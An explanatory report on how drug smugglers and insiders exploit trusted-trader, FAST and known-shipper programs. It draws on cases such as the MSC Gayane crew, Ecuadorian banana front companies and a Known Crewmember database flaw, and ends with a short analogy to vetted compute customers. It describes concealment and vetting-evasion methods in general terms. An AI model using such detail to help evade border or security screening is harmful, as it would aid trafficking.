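# How smugglers and insiders exploit trusted-trader and known-shipper status, and what this implies for pre-verified compute access

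## What trusted status is and how it reduces inspection

Trusted status is an official or contractual standing that a company or person gains by passing checks in advance. It reduces scrutiny of their later shipments, trips or uses. In customs, companies usually get it through a trusted-trader program, in which they agree to meet security criteria and the customs service inspects them less often or clears them faster. The US program is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Traffickers and honest traders both want to use such programs to get goods across a border without a search.

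### Why customs cannot open everything

Unloading a truck by hand is slow, so officers use large X-ray and similar machines to make an image of the load. If the image looks wrong, they follow up with dogs, videoscopes or a manual search. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), testimony for Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that CBP scanned only 27 percent of commercial vehicles entering by land in fiscal 2024, up from 16 percent in fiscal 2020. Congress told CBP in 2021 to plan for scanning every vehicle by 2027, but as of February 2025 CBP did not expect to finish installing the machines it had planned until December 2029. The obstacles are a shortage of field office staff to run the machines and read the images, machine breakdowns, and a lack of room at some crossings. The estimated cost of installing one truck scanner also rose from $1.3 million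 in fiscal 2020 to $4.1 million in fiscal 2023.

The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* requires the government to screen every container arriving at a seaport for signs of high risk, but requires scans or searches only for those it identifies as high-risk. Congress once asked for every US-bound container to be scanned by 2012, but CBP had not sustained rates above 5 percent at the larger ports, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *GAO* (2009), a trade-press account of an audit. During the 2004 presidential campaign, CBP said it physically inspected 6 percent of containers, according to FreightWaves' *CBP says it reviews data on all incoming containers*. A current figure is hard to find because CBP does not disclose how often it stops containers for inspection (S&P Global, 2026).

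When officers can search only some trucks, advance vetting is one way to choose which ones. Suppose they can search 10 trucks in every 100, and half the trucks belong to vetted companies. Searching at random gives every truck a 10 percent chance of being searched. If officers instead search only one of the 50 vetted trucks, they can search nine of the other 50, which raises the chance for those trucks to 18 percent. This finds more contraband than random searching only if vetted trucks are less likely to carry it. A smuggler who gets contraband into a vetted truck cuts the chance of a search from 18 percent to 2 percent.

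### One truckload through CTPAT

A truck carrying car parts from a factory in northern Mexico to an importer in Texas can cross fastest in a lane reserved for Free and Secure Trade (FAST), the program for vetted drivers who carry cargo for CTPAT companies. CBP has these lanes at 11 crossings on the Mexican border and four on the Canadian border. To use one, the manufacturer, the trucking company and the importer must each belong to CTPAT, and the driver must be enrolled in FAST, according to *CBP's FAST Program Exposes Borders to Security Risks* (2021), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General. On the Canadian border, the manufacturer does not have to be a member.

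The trucking company first applies to join. The statute behind CTPAT, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires applicants to show a history of moving cargo internationally, so a newly founded firm should not qualify. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT)* (2013) describes two online profiles that the company then completes. One identifies the business by its owners, tax numbers, years of trading and number of employees. In the other, the company explains in its own words how it and the other businesses in its supply chain meet the security criteria. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) lists twelve groups of criteria, including written procedures for cargo seals, screening of job applicants and business partners, and physical barriers around cargo yards.

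CBP staff search for the company in law-enforcement and trade databases and in public sources such as Google, then compare the results with the profile. If the company passes, CBP certifies it, within 90 days of the application where practicable. CBP does not have to visit the premises before certifying the company.

Benefits nonetheless begin at certification, and the main one is a lower risk score. CBP's Automated Targeting System scores each arriving shipment by applying a set of rules to its data, and a high score makes an examination more likely. For a newly certified company, CBP may cut the score by up to 20 percent of the threshold that marks a shipment as high-risk. If the threshold were 100 points, for example, a shipment that scores 115 could drop to 95 and leave the high-risk group, while one that scores 130 could drop only to 110 and would stay in it. Status at this entry tier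 can therefore outweigh only mild suspicion. The statute sets no such cap for the higher tiers.

The next step is validation, in which a CBP specialist visits the company to check that the practices in its profile exist. CBP is meant by law to visit within a year of certification and at least every four years after that. DHS wrote in 2013 that CBP generally gave at least 30 days' written notice, agreed on the scope with the company, and treated the visit as a joint evaluation rather than an independent audit. Such a visit can establish that a company has locks, seals and written procedures, but it reveals much less about what goes into the trailers during normal operations.

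Granting benefits before the visit has let unqualified carriers receive them. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed in the Process to Certify Carriers* (2011) examined 19 trucking companies that CBP had certified in fiscal 2009. Five of the 11 that CBP had since visited did not meet the minimum criteria. Two carriers received FAST benefits for about three months even though each had failed to address three security requirements in its application. In May 2010 CBP stopped letting newly certified Mexican carriers use the FAST lane before validation and set a 120-day limit for the visit, so the trucking company in the example would have to wait.

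The tiers, as the statute, DHS and GAO describe them, reward each further step:

| Tier | What CBP has established | What the member may gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, certified | The application and background check raise no bar | A capped cut in the risk score; expedited processing |
| 2, validated | A site visit found that the company meets the minimum criteria | A lower score, fewer examinations, and a place at the front of the line when an examination does happen |
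| 3, exceeding | A site visit found practices above the minimum | A further cut in score and examinations, and expedited release at US ports during all threat levels |

Drivers apply separately. They pay a $50 fee and apply online, and CBP's National Targeting Center searches law-enforcement databases for anything against them. If they are conditionally approved, an officer at an enrollment center interviews them, checks their identity documents, takes their fingerprints and makes the final decision. Membership lasts five years, with recurrent searches for new records and warrants during that time. In fiscal 2019 the program had 83,813 drivers, about three quarters of them enrolled for the Canadian border. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Free and Secure Trade* sets out similar conditions for trucks entering Canada, with Canadian trusted-trader programs in place of CTPAT.

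With the four approvals in place, the truck pulls into the FAST lane and the driver presents a card with a radio chip. CBP officials told the DHS Office of Inspector General that officers send FAST shipments to secondary inspection less often because the targeting system gives those shipments lower scores. GAO points out that officers may still examine any shipment for any reason they think necessary.

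CTPAT members accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal 2023. The program had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, of which 30 percent were importers, 18 percent were foreign manufacturers and 18 percent were trucking companies on the Canadian border. CBP ran it with 157 staff in July 2025, roughly one for every 70 members. Because so much trade has some claim to lighter treatment, a weakness in the vetting matters far more than it would in a small pilot scheme.

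### Authorised Economic Operators and known shippers

CTPAT has mutual-recognition arrangements with 19 foreign partners, under which each side can rely on the other's validations. One partner is the European Union, whose equivalent status is Authorised Economic Operator (AEO). The European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme* traces the concept to the World Customs Organization, the international body of customs administrations, which adopted a framework of security standards in 2005. To qualify, an EU company needs a clean customs and tax record, no criminal offences related to its business, proper records and solvency. The security version of the status also requires appropriate safety measures. AEO holders face fewer physical and documentary checks, and holders of the security version get advance notice when customs selects a shipment for a physical security check.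 Customs authorities in every member state recognise AEO status granted by any other, so a company approved by mistake in one country is trusted in all of them.

A known shipper is a sender of air cargo whose legitimacy an airline or freight forwarder has established under aviation security rules. *Security of Air Cargo Shipments, Operations, and Facilities* (Elias, 2018) dates the American version to the 1990s and reports that the government's database lists millions of known shippers. Only they may send cargo on passenger aircraft, so the status works mainly as a condition of entry. It no longer replaces inspection on those aircraft, because since August 2010 all their cargo has also had to pass a physical screening, and a check of the shipper's identity does not count as one. But that screening is meant to find bombs, and some of the approved methods, such as explosives dogs and trace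 detectors, would not detect a box of cocaine. The reliability of a listing also depends on how well the shipper was vetted.

### The company, its people and the shipment

The four approvals for the truckload are based on the distinction between the company that CBP vetted, the people who act for it and the particular shipment. This distinction matters for every kind of abuse, since one of the three can be compromised while the others are sound. A front company, which trades or appears to trade lawfully to hide who is really using it and for what, may pass vetting with flawless paperwork. An honest trucking firm may employ a driver who works for traffickers, for money or under threat. An honest firm with honest drivers may haul a trailer in which a stranger has hidden drugs, because each handover along the supply chain is a chance to tamper with the cargo.

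CBP checks the company and the driver more thoroughly than the shipment. It reviews the company when it joins the program and at least every four years after that, and it checks the driver at enrollment and through recurrent database searches. It also assesses each shipment, but most trucks cross without even a scan, so their assessment depends largely on data and on what an officer notices at the booth. Trusted status therefore reduces inspection of whatever is in the trailer that day on the basis of evidence about the company and the driver.

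### What counts as exploitation

Trusted status is exploited when contraband receives less scrutiny because of a status, a clean record or a trusted position. A trusted company can also be involved in smuggling without its status having reduced scrutiny. CBP's term "security incident" covers both cases. It includes events such as a drug seizure anywhere in a member's supply chain, and officials told GAO that staff may log every member connected with a load before they work out which one was culpable. In one of GAO's examples, an air carrier that belonged to CTPAT transported khat, a controlled substance, to a large American airport. The carrier's membership may have made no difference to whether officers looked at that cargo.

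The link is hard for outsiders to prove because CBP does not publish its inspection rates. The strongest evidence is a sign that smugglers chose a firm, driver or lane because they expected lighter inspection.

Some abuse depends on a formal certificate, as when smugglers enroll their own trucking company in CTPAT, set up their own firm as a known shipper, or use a driver's FAST card to take drugs through a FAST lane. Other abuse relies on an informal reputation for low risk. According to Europol, the EU's police agency, traffickers in European ports use the term "green line" for shipments that customs is unlikely to inspect, handled by companies where the traffickers have insiders. In rip-on/rip-off smuggling, a gang places drugs in a legitimate container before it ships and removes them before the lawful owner receives it. The gang needs an owner whose containers attract little attention,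 whether or not that owner holds a certificate. Smugglers working with a corrupt border officer need neither a certificate nor a reputation, because the officer can wave through a truck from a company that nobody has vetted.

### Pre-verified compute customers

Providers of computing power or AI models can grant a similar status. A pre-verified compute customer has been vetted in advance by the provider and can then use large amounts of computing power, or restricted AI models, with fewer checks per use. The provider vets an organisation, but the account is used by its employees or anyone else who has their login details. The original vetting does not cover the new jobs they run, just as vetting a trader does not cover the trader's later shipments.

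## Smugglers who gain trusted or known-shipper status for their own companies

The security criteria for trusted status are largely meant to keep strangers away from the cargo, so they do not help when the owner is the smuggler. The owner decides who enters the yard, controls the seals and hires the staff, so drugs can go in at the packing line before anyone closes the container. The company might even pass a site visit, because a trafficker also wants to protect the warehouse from theft.

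An Associated Press report on Ecuador's banana trade, carried in 2023 by the American broadcaster KION, described traffickers who set up front companies to look like legitimate exporters, others who acquired real businesses, including plantations, and existing companies that were willing to take part. A new front company has no history for customs to examine, but an acquired company comes with the history its previous owners built. A company whose honest owner later turns to smuggling, or gives in to threats, has a genuine history of its own.

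### New front companies

A new front company is cheap to set up but fairly easy to suspect. In September 2026 a US court sentenced an Atlanta man to ten years in prison for importing cocaine through sham produce companies and laundering the proceeds. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's announcement, *Operator of Sham Produce Companies Sentenced to Federal Prison for Cocaine Importation* (2026), says one of these companies coordinated a shipment from Mexico in which agents in Laredo found 119 pounds of cocaine in December 2022. The cocaine was among electronic transformers addressed to a farmers market. Eleven months later, agents at McAllen found about 66 pounds in a load of limes bound for another of the companies. The announcement doesn't mention any trusted status, and the companies might have struggled to get it because CTPAT applicants must show a history of moving cargo internationally.

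AEO status is less strict about age, at least in the United Kingdom. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), normally examines an applicant's customs and tax record over the previous three years. HMRC's *Authorised Economic Operator Criteria* says that it uses whatever records exist for a younger business. *Managing and control of authorisations*, also from HMRC, says that officials visit the site before every AEO authorisation. A patient trafficker could still pass by paying taxes on time and shipping legal goods for a few years. The authorisation has no expiry date. HMRC reviews holders periodically but leaves regular monitoring mainly to the business itself, which doesn't protect against a trafficker who runs the business.

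Background checks on owners and managers can also miss smugglers who have no criminal record. Europol found that criminal networks register companies in the names of strawmen without criminal records, often relatives or friends of members, according to AML Intelligence, a trade publication on financial crime. Europol listed logistics, including transport and import/export companies, among the three sectors most affected by infiltration. In July 2024, Ecuadorian police found almost six tonnes of cocaine in a banana container at Guayaquil and arrested eight people, including the exporting company's manager, head of operations and inspector. None of the eight had a criminal record, according to Primicias' *Decomisan seis toneladas de cocaína en el puerto de Guayaquil* (2024). The arrests do not establish guilt, but if the police are right, a criminal record check would have missed all eight.

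Some groups set up trucking companies instead of trading companies. Primicias' *Así operaba la organización narco* reported that one network had created its own transport firms. Ecuadorian police accused the network in March 2025 of moving more than 38 tonnes of drugs in two years. The DEA's *Final Defendant Sentenced In Scheme To Use Fresno Trucking Front* (2014) announced the last sentence in a similar American scheme, which moved cocaine into Canada.

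### Bought companies and owners who turn

Smugglers who lack a trade history can acquire one by buying an established company. The World Customs Organization's *Infiltration of maritime cargo supply chains*, a report on drug seizures in 2023 and 2024, describes crime networks whose members posed as legitimate businessmen and bought banana exporters and importers with an extensive trade history. Others gained control of established businesses without buying them. A network that controls both the exporter and the importer controls the shipment from the packing shed to the European warehouse.

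If the company holds a certificate, its new owner may be able to keep using it for some time. Suppose a buyer took over a CTPAT member just after a CBP visit, kept the staff and did not report the sale. The buyer could ship under the old assessment until a database check exposed the change or CBP visited again, up to four years later. AEO status could be even more useful, because the buyer would get advance notice of physical security checks and know which container to abandon, unless customs withheld the notice.

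In October 2024, Spanish investigators found 13,062 kilos of cocaine in a banana container at Algeciras, the largest load ever seized in one container in Europe. The consignee was a fruit importer in the Valencia region that had received large quantities of fruit from Ecuador for years. According to the Spanish tax agency's announcement, *A shipment of 13 tons of cocaine was intercepted in Algeciras* (Agencia Tributaria, 2024), that history made the importer's shipments "extremely difficult" to analyse and inspect. This is unusually direct evidence, from the agency that does the inspecting, that a long trading record lowers scrutiny even without a certificate. That record did not protect this load, because the exporter appeared in customs and police databases for earlier trafficking, Ecuadorian police profiled the shipment and alerted Spain, and the scanner image did not match the declared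 cargo. When the agency published its account, police had arrested one partner in the importing company and were looking for its two managers, and no court had decided whether the firm was guilty.

An honest owner may also start smuggling for money or under threat. In July 2008 someone killed the owner of a CTPAT trucking company in Aguascalientes, Mexico. Mexican authorities suspected drug gangs, but the murder was still unsolved when the Associated Press reported on it in November 2009. A former operations chief of Mexico's customs agency said exporters had become worried about organised crime targeting US-certified companies. An American trade lawyer knew of a Mexican trucking company that had wanted to join CTPAT but pulled out, apparently because its owners thought membership would make them a more attractive target. If the lawyer was right about their reason, a trusted-trader program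 can deter the cautious applicants its administrators would most like to have.

### The banana exporter in Machala

In the Machala case, a company combined honest trade and smuggling on a large scale. A criminal group that the World Customs Organization calls Spanish ran a banana-exporting company in Machala, a port city in southern Ecuador, and sent the fruit to Spanish companies that its members also controlled. Workers at honest fruit businesses in Europe have found cocaine in boxes and called the police, but that was unlikely here because the recipients belonged to the same network.

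The investigation began in July 2023, when Spanish customs and police learned of the network. They found that it could send 40 containers a month to Europe, mainly through Algeciras and Vigo, and that some of them carried drugs. They then watched its shipments and picked out a batch of 15 containers due in early August. On August 23 they found 9,436 kilos of cocaine packed inside banana boxes in one refrigerated container, according to Agencia Tributaria's *Seized in Algeciras Port, the largest cache of cocaine* (2023). The packages carried more than 30 logos, which investigators matched to different criminal groups due to receive the drugs. According to Spain in English (2023), the container should have held 1,080 boxes of bananas for delivery in Portugal, and the police had made no arrests when they announced the seizure. The public account of the network therefore comes mostly from investigators,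 not from a trial.

The World Customs Organization adds that many of the 40 monthly containers were lawful. Nobody has published how many, but a hypothetical example shows how lawful containers help the smuggler. Suppose one container in 15 carries cocaine and customs opens one in 20 at random. Customs then opens two of the company's containers a month and takes seven or eight months, on average, to open a loaded one. By then the company has sent about 300 containers, 20 of them loaded, and 19 loads have got through. Officers have also opened 14 containers of ordinary bananas, each of which makes the company look safer. If that clean record persuades customs to halve its inspection rate, about 39 loads get through before the first discovery.

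Neither Agencia Tributaria nor the World Customs Organization mentions AEO or any other certification in this case. The exporter was outside the EU, so any application for the EU status would have come from its Spanish partners. The trade on record was large, regular and mostly ordinary-looking, which may have given the network all the trust it needed.

### Companies that survive a seizure

A company that is caught once can often claim that somebody else put the drugs in its container. Spanish investigators described a network around an Albanian businessman that used this defence (Agencia Tributaria, 2024). After the Dutch authorities seized more than 1,100 kilos of cocaine from one of its containers in 2020, the network switched to loads of 15 to 40 kilos, hidden in the structure of several containers going to the same importer. If customs found one load, the exporting company denied any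 part in it. The denial was plausible because gangs do hide drugs in the structure of honest companies' containers. Some fruit importers faked a lawful trade relationship to bring the drugs in.

The network had six companies in Ecuador and four in Spain, according to Primicias' *Mafia albanesa operaba con 'información privilegiada' y 'empresarios exitosos' en Ecuador*, and Ecuador's antinarcotics chief said the network could not account for about $32 million. Police arrested 32 people in three countries and attributed 3,210 kilos of cocaine seized between 2019 and 2022 to the network, Diario Digital (2024) reported. Europol later gave the example of a gang leader in Marbella who imported Ecuadorian bananas, owned sports centres and had an Albanian accomplice in Ecuador. This is probably the same network, since the details match closely. Europol had identified 821 especially threatening criminal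 networks in the EU and judged that 86 percent of them could infiltrate the legal economy, according to Fortune (2024).

Other companies or networks have kept trading after the authorities found cocaine. One Ecuadorian banana exporter continued for about three more years after police found 28 kilos in a container and prosecutors sought the arrest of the company's owner, according to the broadcaster TC Televisión. In November 2025 the Spanish government announced that it had broken up a network importing cocaine from Ecuador and seized more than two tonnes hidden in fruit at Valencia. A year earlier, the authorities had seized more than 500 kilos from a container that the same network imported through Vigo, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Intervenidas más de dos toneladas de cocaína escondida entre fruta* (2025). Investigators sometimes let a suspect keep trading to learn more, so the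 year's gap does not prove that customs missed anything.

The possibility of denial also makes it hard to count complicit companies. The World Customs Organization recorded 564 seizures from banana containers in 2023 and 2024:

| How the cocaine was hidden | Seizures | Total cocaine | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the container's structure or rear wall | 260 | 28.2 tonnes | 108 kg |
| In the cargo space, classed as rip-on/rip-off | 135 | 82.7 tonnes | 613 kg |
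| Inside banana boxes, with no insider identified | 169 | 230.4 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes |

The loads inside banana boxes make up about two thirds of the cocaine by weight, and they best fit a guilty exporter or importer. But the organisation does not know whether the companies were complicit, and it thinks that many of these loads were rip-on/rip-off jobs. Criminals can swap boxes while a container is on the road to the port. A guilty company can also look innocent, as the Albanian businessman's network hid small loads in container structures so that its exporter would look like a victim. These figures therefore cannot be used to estimate, even roughly, the share of seizures that involved a guilty company.

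### Convicted owners and the missing certificates

Courts have convicted many owners of trucking or import companies, but public reports rarely show that the owner's company held CTPAT or AEO status. In June 2025 a US court sentenced the owner of a small Kentucky trucking fleet to 28 years for a cocaine conspiracy in which he used the company's trucks for trips to the southern border, according to Overdrive's *Small-fleet owner gets 28 years in prison for cocaine distribution charges* (2025). The owner of a trucking company in McAllen, Texas, got 25 years after arranging for drivers to take dozens of kilograms of narcotics to the Chicago area in hollowed-out wheel axles, as reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *Trucking company owner sentenced to 25 years for Mexico-to-Chicago drug pipeline*. These convictions show that owners misuse their own fleets, but not that trusted-trader status helped them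 move drugs across a border.

Secrecy is part of the reason. When the Associated Press wrote about CTPAT in 2009, the government kept the membership list secret, citing national security and trade secrets, although some members advertised their status to win customers. A reporter or researcher who reads about a convicted owner may therefore have no way to check whether the owner's company was a member. Prosecutors also have little reason to mention membership, since they can prove a drug conspiracy without showing how the targeting system scored the truck.

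Smugglers may also have found it easier to use another company's status. The former Mexican customs official told the newspaper *El Norte* that they once created fly-by-night businesses but had since moved to major trucking corporations. The official gave no figures, but the shift is plausible because qualifying one's own company takes years and puts the owners' names in a government file, while a bribed driver at a certified company costs much less and can be replaced. FreightWaves' *MSC loses preferred customs status over cocaine bust on ship* describes smugglers using a certified company rather than joining the program themselves. The shipping line temporarily lost its CTPAT certificate in 2019 because smugglers had put cocaine aboard two of its ships. Offenders probably own some certified companies, given how readily they buy established ones, but the public record gives no basis for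 saying how many.

### How a sender becomes a known shipper

In air cargo, the government leaves much of the vouching for shippers to private companies. Elias traces the known-shipper scheme to Federal Aviation Administration procedures for airlines and freight forwarders to review the security practices of their frequent customers. Freight forwarders collect cargo from many senders and arrange its transport. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the scheme after a 2001 law made it responsible for aviation security. At that time, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2002), a shipper qualified by having an established business history with an airline or forwarder.

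A front company could build that history by sending harmless parcels and paying its bills. The company judging the history also earns money from the sender, which gives it a reason to be lenient. About 80 percent of shippers used forwarders in 2002, and forwarders operated some 10,000 facilities across the United States, so a shipper looking for a lenient forwarder had many places to try. Only forwarders with a TSA-approved security program could put freight on passenger aircraft, but TSA inspectors had found numerous violations by forwarders and airlines in routine checks.

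TSA then built a central database of people and businesses that routinely ship by air. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) found problems with the reliability of the information and with how TSA used it to identify shippers who might pose a risk. TSA also required airlines to inspect some cargo at random but exempted certain cargo, and GAO thought these exemptions could create weaknesses. TSA had no measures of whether airlines and forwarders were complying adequately, and it did not systematically use the results of its own audits to decide whom to inspect next.

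GAO made six recommendations and later marked five as implemented. At a follow-up some time after August 2007, one was still in progress. It asked TSA to make sure that the data for its planned system for identifying high-risk cargo were complete, accurate and current. In May 2006, TSA had issued a rule establishing an industry-wide database for vetting all shipments on passenger aircraft. The check compares the shipper's name and address with the database. A match shows that the shipper is listed, but not that the person handing over the box works for that shipper or that the business still belongs to the people the forwarder once knew.

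Compulsory physical screening makes a false listing less dangerous, but it also requires trust in the companies that do the screening. TSA lets airlines and forwarders screen cargo away from the airport and, in some cases, lets shippers and manufacturers do it themselves. Approved sites must follow strict rules for keeping screened cargo secure until it is loaded. If a smuggler owned such a site, the smuggler's employees would be screening the smuggler's cargo. This risk is inferred from the program's design, not from a reported case.

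### What known-shipper status is worth to a smuggler

Nobody has published a reliable count of how often smugglers have falsified, borrowed or bought known-shipper status. Counting prosecutions would be a poor substitute, because a drug trafficker who also lied to a forwarder would face drug charges, and prosecutors might never mention the lie when they announce the case. TSA also treats the details of how it assesses cargo risk as sensitive security information, which limits what outsiders can learn about a weakness after someone has exploited it.

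The program's design is a better reason to expect few drug cases. The program is meant to stop bombs, and a sender needs known-shipper status only for passenger aircraft, which carried 5.5 percent of domestic air cargo by weight in 2016, according to Elias. A smuggler sending a box from Los Angeles to New York could use a cargo airline instead, and as of 2018 the United States had no general requirement to screen what those planes carried. The status would be more useful on international routes, where passenger aircraft carried about 38.5 percent of the cargo to and from the United States. Even there, a trafficker who had bribed an airport worker could get a bag onto the plane without the status. Low demand for the status therefore probably explains the small number of drug cases better than good vetting does. Someone planning to bomb a passenger plane would have far more reason to want the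 status, but would still have to get the device past physical screening.

A smuggler may gain more from an informal reputation as a regular, high-volume shipper than from formal known-shipper status. CBP runs data on US-bound air cargo through its targeting system before loading to look for explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. GAO estimated that the system selects less than 0.5 percent of shipments for manual review, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*. CBP attributes the high rate of compliance to most shipments coming from known, high-volume shippers. That may well be true, but if CBP rarely looks closely at such shippers, it would also be slow to notice if one of them had changed owners.

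### The register of trusted airline crew

Smugglers would not need to pass any vetting if they could add their own names to the list of trusted people. In April 2024, two security researchers found that this was possible in Known Crewmember, a program that lets pilots and flight attendants skip airport security screening, even on personal trips. An officer at a special lane checks the airline's own staff records to confirm that the person currently works there. The program included 77 airlines, and some small airlines kept their records through a website run by an outside vendor.

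ian.sh's *Bypassing airport security via SQL injection* describes a basic security flaw in the website that let outsiders log in as an administrator for one of these airlines. They could then add anyone to the airline's crew list with no further check. The people who found the flaw added a fictitious employee with a test photograph. When they queried the system, it approved this person both to skip screening and to sit in the cockpit, which some off-duty pilots may do. This could have worked even if the airline, its real pilots and the background checks on them were all sound.

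The researchers reported the flaw to the authorities that month, and by May 7 DHS had confirmed that the vendor's site was disconnected from the program. TSA disputed how serious the flaw was. According to the researchers, its press office said nobody could have used the flaw to get through a checkpoint, because TSA vets new members before issuing the barcode they show there. The researchers replied that officers could type in an employee number instead of scanning a barcode, and that an intruder could have put a new name and photograph on the record of an already vetted crew member.

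They mention no criminal use of the flaw, and the only false entry they describe is their own test. This is mildly reassuring at best, because an intruder who had used the flaw successfully would have looked like any other airline crew member to the checkpoint officer.

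## Drivers, crews and border officers who misuse their position

In 2009 the Associated Press reported that Mexican trucking companies made up only 6 percent of CTPAT's members but accounted for half of its 71 security violations in the previous two years. According to the version Fox News published, the program had 9,500 members, so about 570 Mexican companies had about 35 violations. That is one for every 16 companies, compared with about one for every 250 other members. A gang may have bribed or threatened a driver, so a violation does not mean that the company's owners were smugglers.

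The gap is partly due to CTPAT also including importers and customs brokers, who rarely drive goods across a border themselves. The number of violations is also a minimum, because it leaves out every smuggled load that got through. Most trucks in the program stopped at the border for about 20 seconds, and nine out of ten entered without anyone looking at the cargo. If officers had picked the tenth truck at random, each load they found would have implied about nine that they missed. They did not pick at random, so the real number missed per load found was probably lower.

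### What a driver can do alone

Stephen Flynn, a security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Associated Press that truckers did not feel safe refusing bribes, whatever their employers had agreed with the US government. He called this the "plata o plomo" dilemma, Spanish shorthand for a bribe or a bullet. The AP report quotes experts, a lawyer and company owners, but no driver who had faced the choice. Such threats are still a serious problem for any vetting scheme, because a gang can threaten a driver with a clean record as easily as one with a criminal past.

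A driver who gives in can get around some of the security measures without help from anyone else at the company. The driver decides where to stop on the way to the bridge, and so can let a gang into the trailer. The program requires cable locks on the doors, but smugglers have cut the locks and glued them back together, or taken the doors off at the hinges. The driver then takes the load to the fast lane, which at Laredo's World Trade Bridge handled nearly 700 trucks a day.

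Other checks depend on people the driver does not control. The company must send customs a list of the cargo at least 30 minutes before the truck arrives, and officers review it for signs of risk. Many companies also track their trucks. Daniel Hastings, who owned a customs house with offices at five crossings on the Texas border, cited cases in which a Mexican carrier noticed an unscheduled stop and phoned US customs. To be sure of evading the tracking, a gang would also need help from the person monitoring it. But it might decide that the driver's help is enough, because nine in ten trucks go unexamined.

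### Did the status or the route attract the gangs?

If certified status attracted the gangs, they should have preferred certified trucks to uncertified ones on the same bridge, and several people believed they did. Dave McIntyre, a former director of a homeland security center at Texas A&M University, said the system "just tells the bad guys who to target." A gang could identify the members that advertised their status. The former Mexican customs official's account of exporters' fears also supports this view. None of this testimony gives the number of certified and uncertified companies the gangs approached.

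The route could explain much of the difference without any such preference. Every Mexican carrier that crosses at Laredo uses a major drug route, whether or not it has a certificate, while an importer in Ohio with the same status runs no trucks there. CBP seems to have recognised this, since it inspected Mexican carriers every year and other members every three years.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the number of smuggled loads officers found per thousand trucks searched, for certified and uncertified carriers at the same crossing. The searches would have to be random, because officers who follow risk scores search the two groups at different rates and for different reasons. The Associated Press had no such figures.

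Certification might also deter some smugglers. Leonardo Varela, who owned a trucking company with 54 tractor-trailers in Reynosa, joined the program to avoid losing clients. His yard had cameras, a guard who wrote down visitors' license plates and an employee who tracked the trucks by computer. He was building a bigger yard with 128 cameras and an infirmary for drug-testing drivers. He said he did not fear the smugglers, though an owner who did might have been reluctant to tell a reporter. Mexican carriers probably had so many violations because of their route, but their certified status may have influenced which of them the gangs approached.

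### The crew of the MSC Gayane

A ship's officers have more freedom than a truck driver because they can spend days at sea without meeting a customs officer. On June 17, 2019, US agents in Philadelphia seized 19.76 tons of cocaine from the MSC Gayane, a container ship bound for Europe (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania, *Federal Government Conducts Unprecedented Seizure of Massive Cargo Ship*, 2019). Prosecutors called it the largest cocaine seizure in CBP's 230-year history. Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC), which leased the ship, was a CTPAT member and is now the world's largest container line.

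The crew had loaded the drugs at sea. Speedboats approached on several nights off South America, and crew members used the ship's crane to lift cargo nets full of cocaine aboard. They bent railings and pulled back container doors to put the packages inside, then closed the containers with fake seals, according to the same office's *MSC Gayane Crew Member Sentenced to 5+ Years for Conspiracy*. The containers already held lawful goods such as wine, dried nuts and scrap metal. One seaman told investigators that the speedboats had also delivered the seals, according to Good Morning America's *New details in $1 billion drug bust*.

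Eight of the 22 crew members took part, and all eight pleaded guilty. The most senior was Bosko Markovic, the chief mate and second in command. He was in charge of the cargo plan and picked seven containers for the cocaine, according to FreightWaves' *20 tons of coke = 40+ years in prison for MSC container-ship crew*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Seven years in prison for chief mate of cargo vessel* (2021) reported that a prosecutor said a scheme of this size would probably have been impossible without him. Markovic expected more than $1 million for one voyage, when his salary was about $108,000 a year.

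Markovic could choose the containers by himself, and anyone with a fake seal could close one, but he could not move 20 tons of cocaine alone. The traffickers had recruited four men in Montenegro before the voyage, and those men recruited four more on board. A rule that two people must be present whenever anyone opens a container would not have helped much, because the chief mate could have brought another member of the conspiracy. Such a rule protects against an insider only if the insider cannot choose or recruit the second person.

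MSC later told the court in a letter that it had expanded its use of guards and of cameras that outside specialists monitor remotely in real time. It said it was also speeding up the introduction of containers that send an alert if someone opens or tampers with them. FreightWaves' *How shipping giant MSC reacted to billion-dollar cocaine bust* reported that the company expected its added security to cost more than $100 million from 2019 through 2024.

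#### Money and threats on board

Several of the men said they had acted out of fear. Aleksandar Kavaja, the ship's electrician, told the court that a stranger had cornered him in a café in Montenegro five days before he sailed. He said the stranger knew where his family lived, gave him a phone and told him he now worked for the smugglers. Prosecutors said Kavaja had taken part knowingly and was to receive about $50,000, roughly a year's pay. The judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The final cargo ship crewman charged in a 20-ton Philly cocaine bust* (2021).

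Vladimir Penda, the fourth engineer, was one of the men recruited on board. His lawyer said he had refused twice before realising that it was unsafe to refuse, and that he was paid only €4,000 to carry the drugs from the crane to the containers. The judge sentenced him to 70 months, below the recommended minimum of 135, according to FreightWaves' *Shipping's billion-dollar coke bust*.

Defendants have an obvious reason to claim that someone forced them, and the court could not question the stranger in the café, but the fear was probably real. When a Montenegrin newspaper wrongly reported that Penda was cooperating with the Americans, some of his relatives went into hiding. Smugglers can also combine a threat with a payment, as both sides' accounts of Kavaja suggest. A crew member who has taken the money then has a second reason to stay silent, because he has committed a crime.

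The other sentences ranged from five years for the junior crew members to seven for Markovic and the engineer cadet, Nenad Ilic. Ivan Durasevic, the second mate, got six and a half years, according to The Maritime Executive's *Two More MSC Gayane Crewmembers Sentenced for Cocaine Smuggling* (2021).

#### What happened to MSC's trusted status

CBP suspended MSC from CTPAT on June 18, the day after the seizure, for an initial 90 days, according to Mohawk Global's customer notice *MSC CTPAT Suspended* (2019). The seizure was the second large one of cocaine from an MSC ship in Philadelphia that year. MSC told its customers to expect only minimal disruption, with possible extra inspections of some containers from South and Central America, according to FreightWaves. The company could still do business in the United States.

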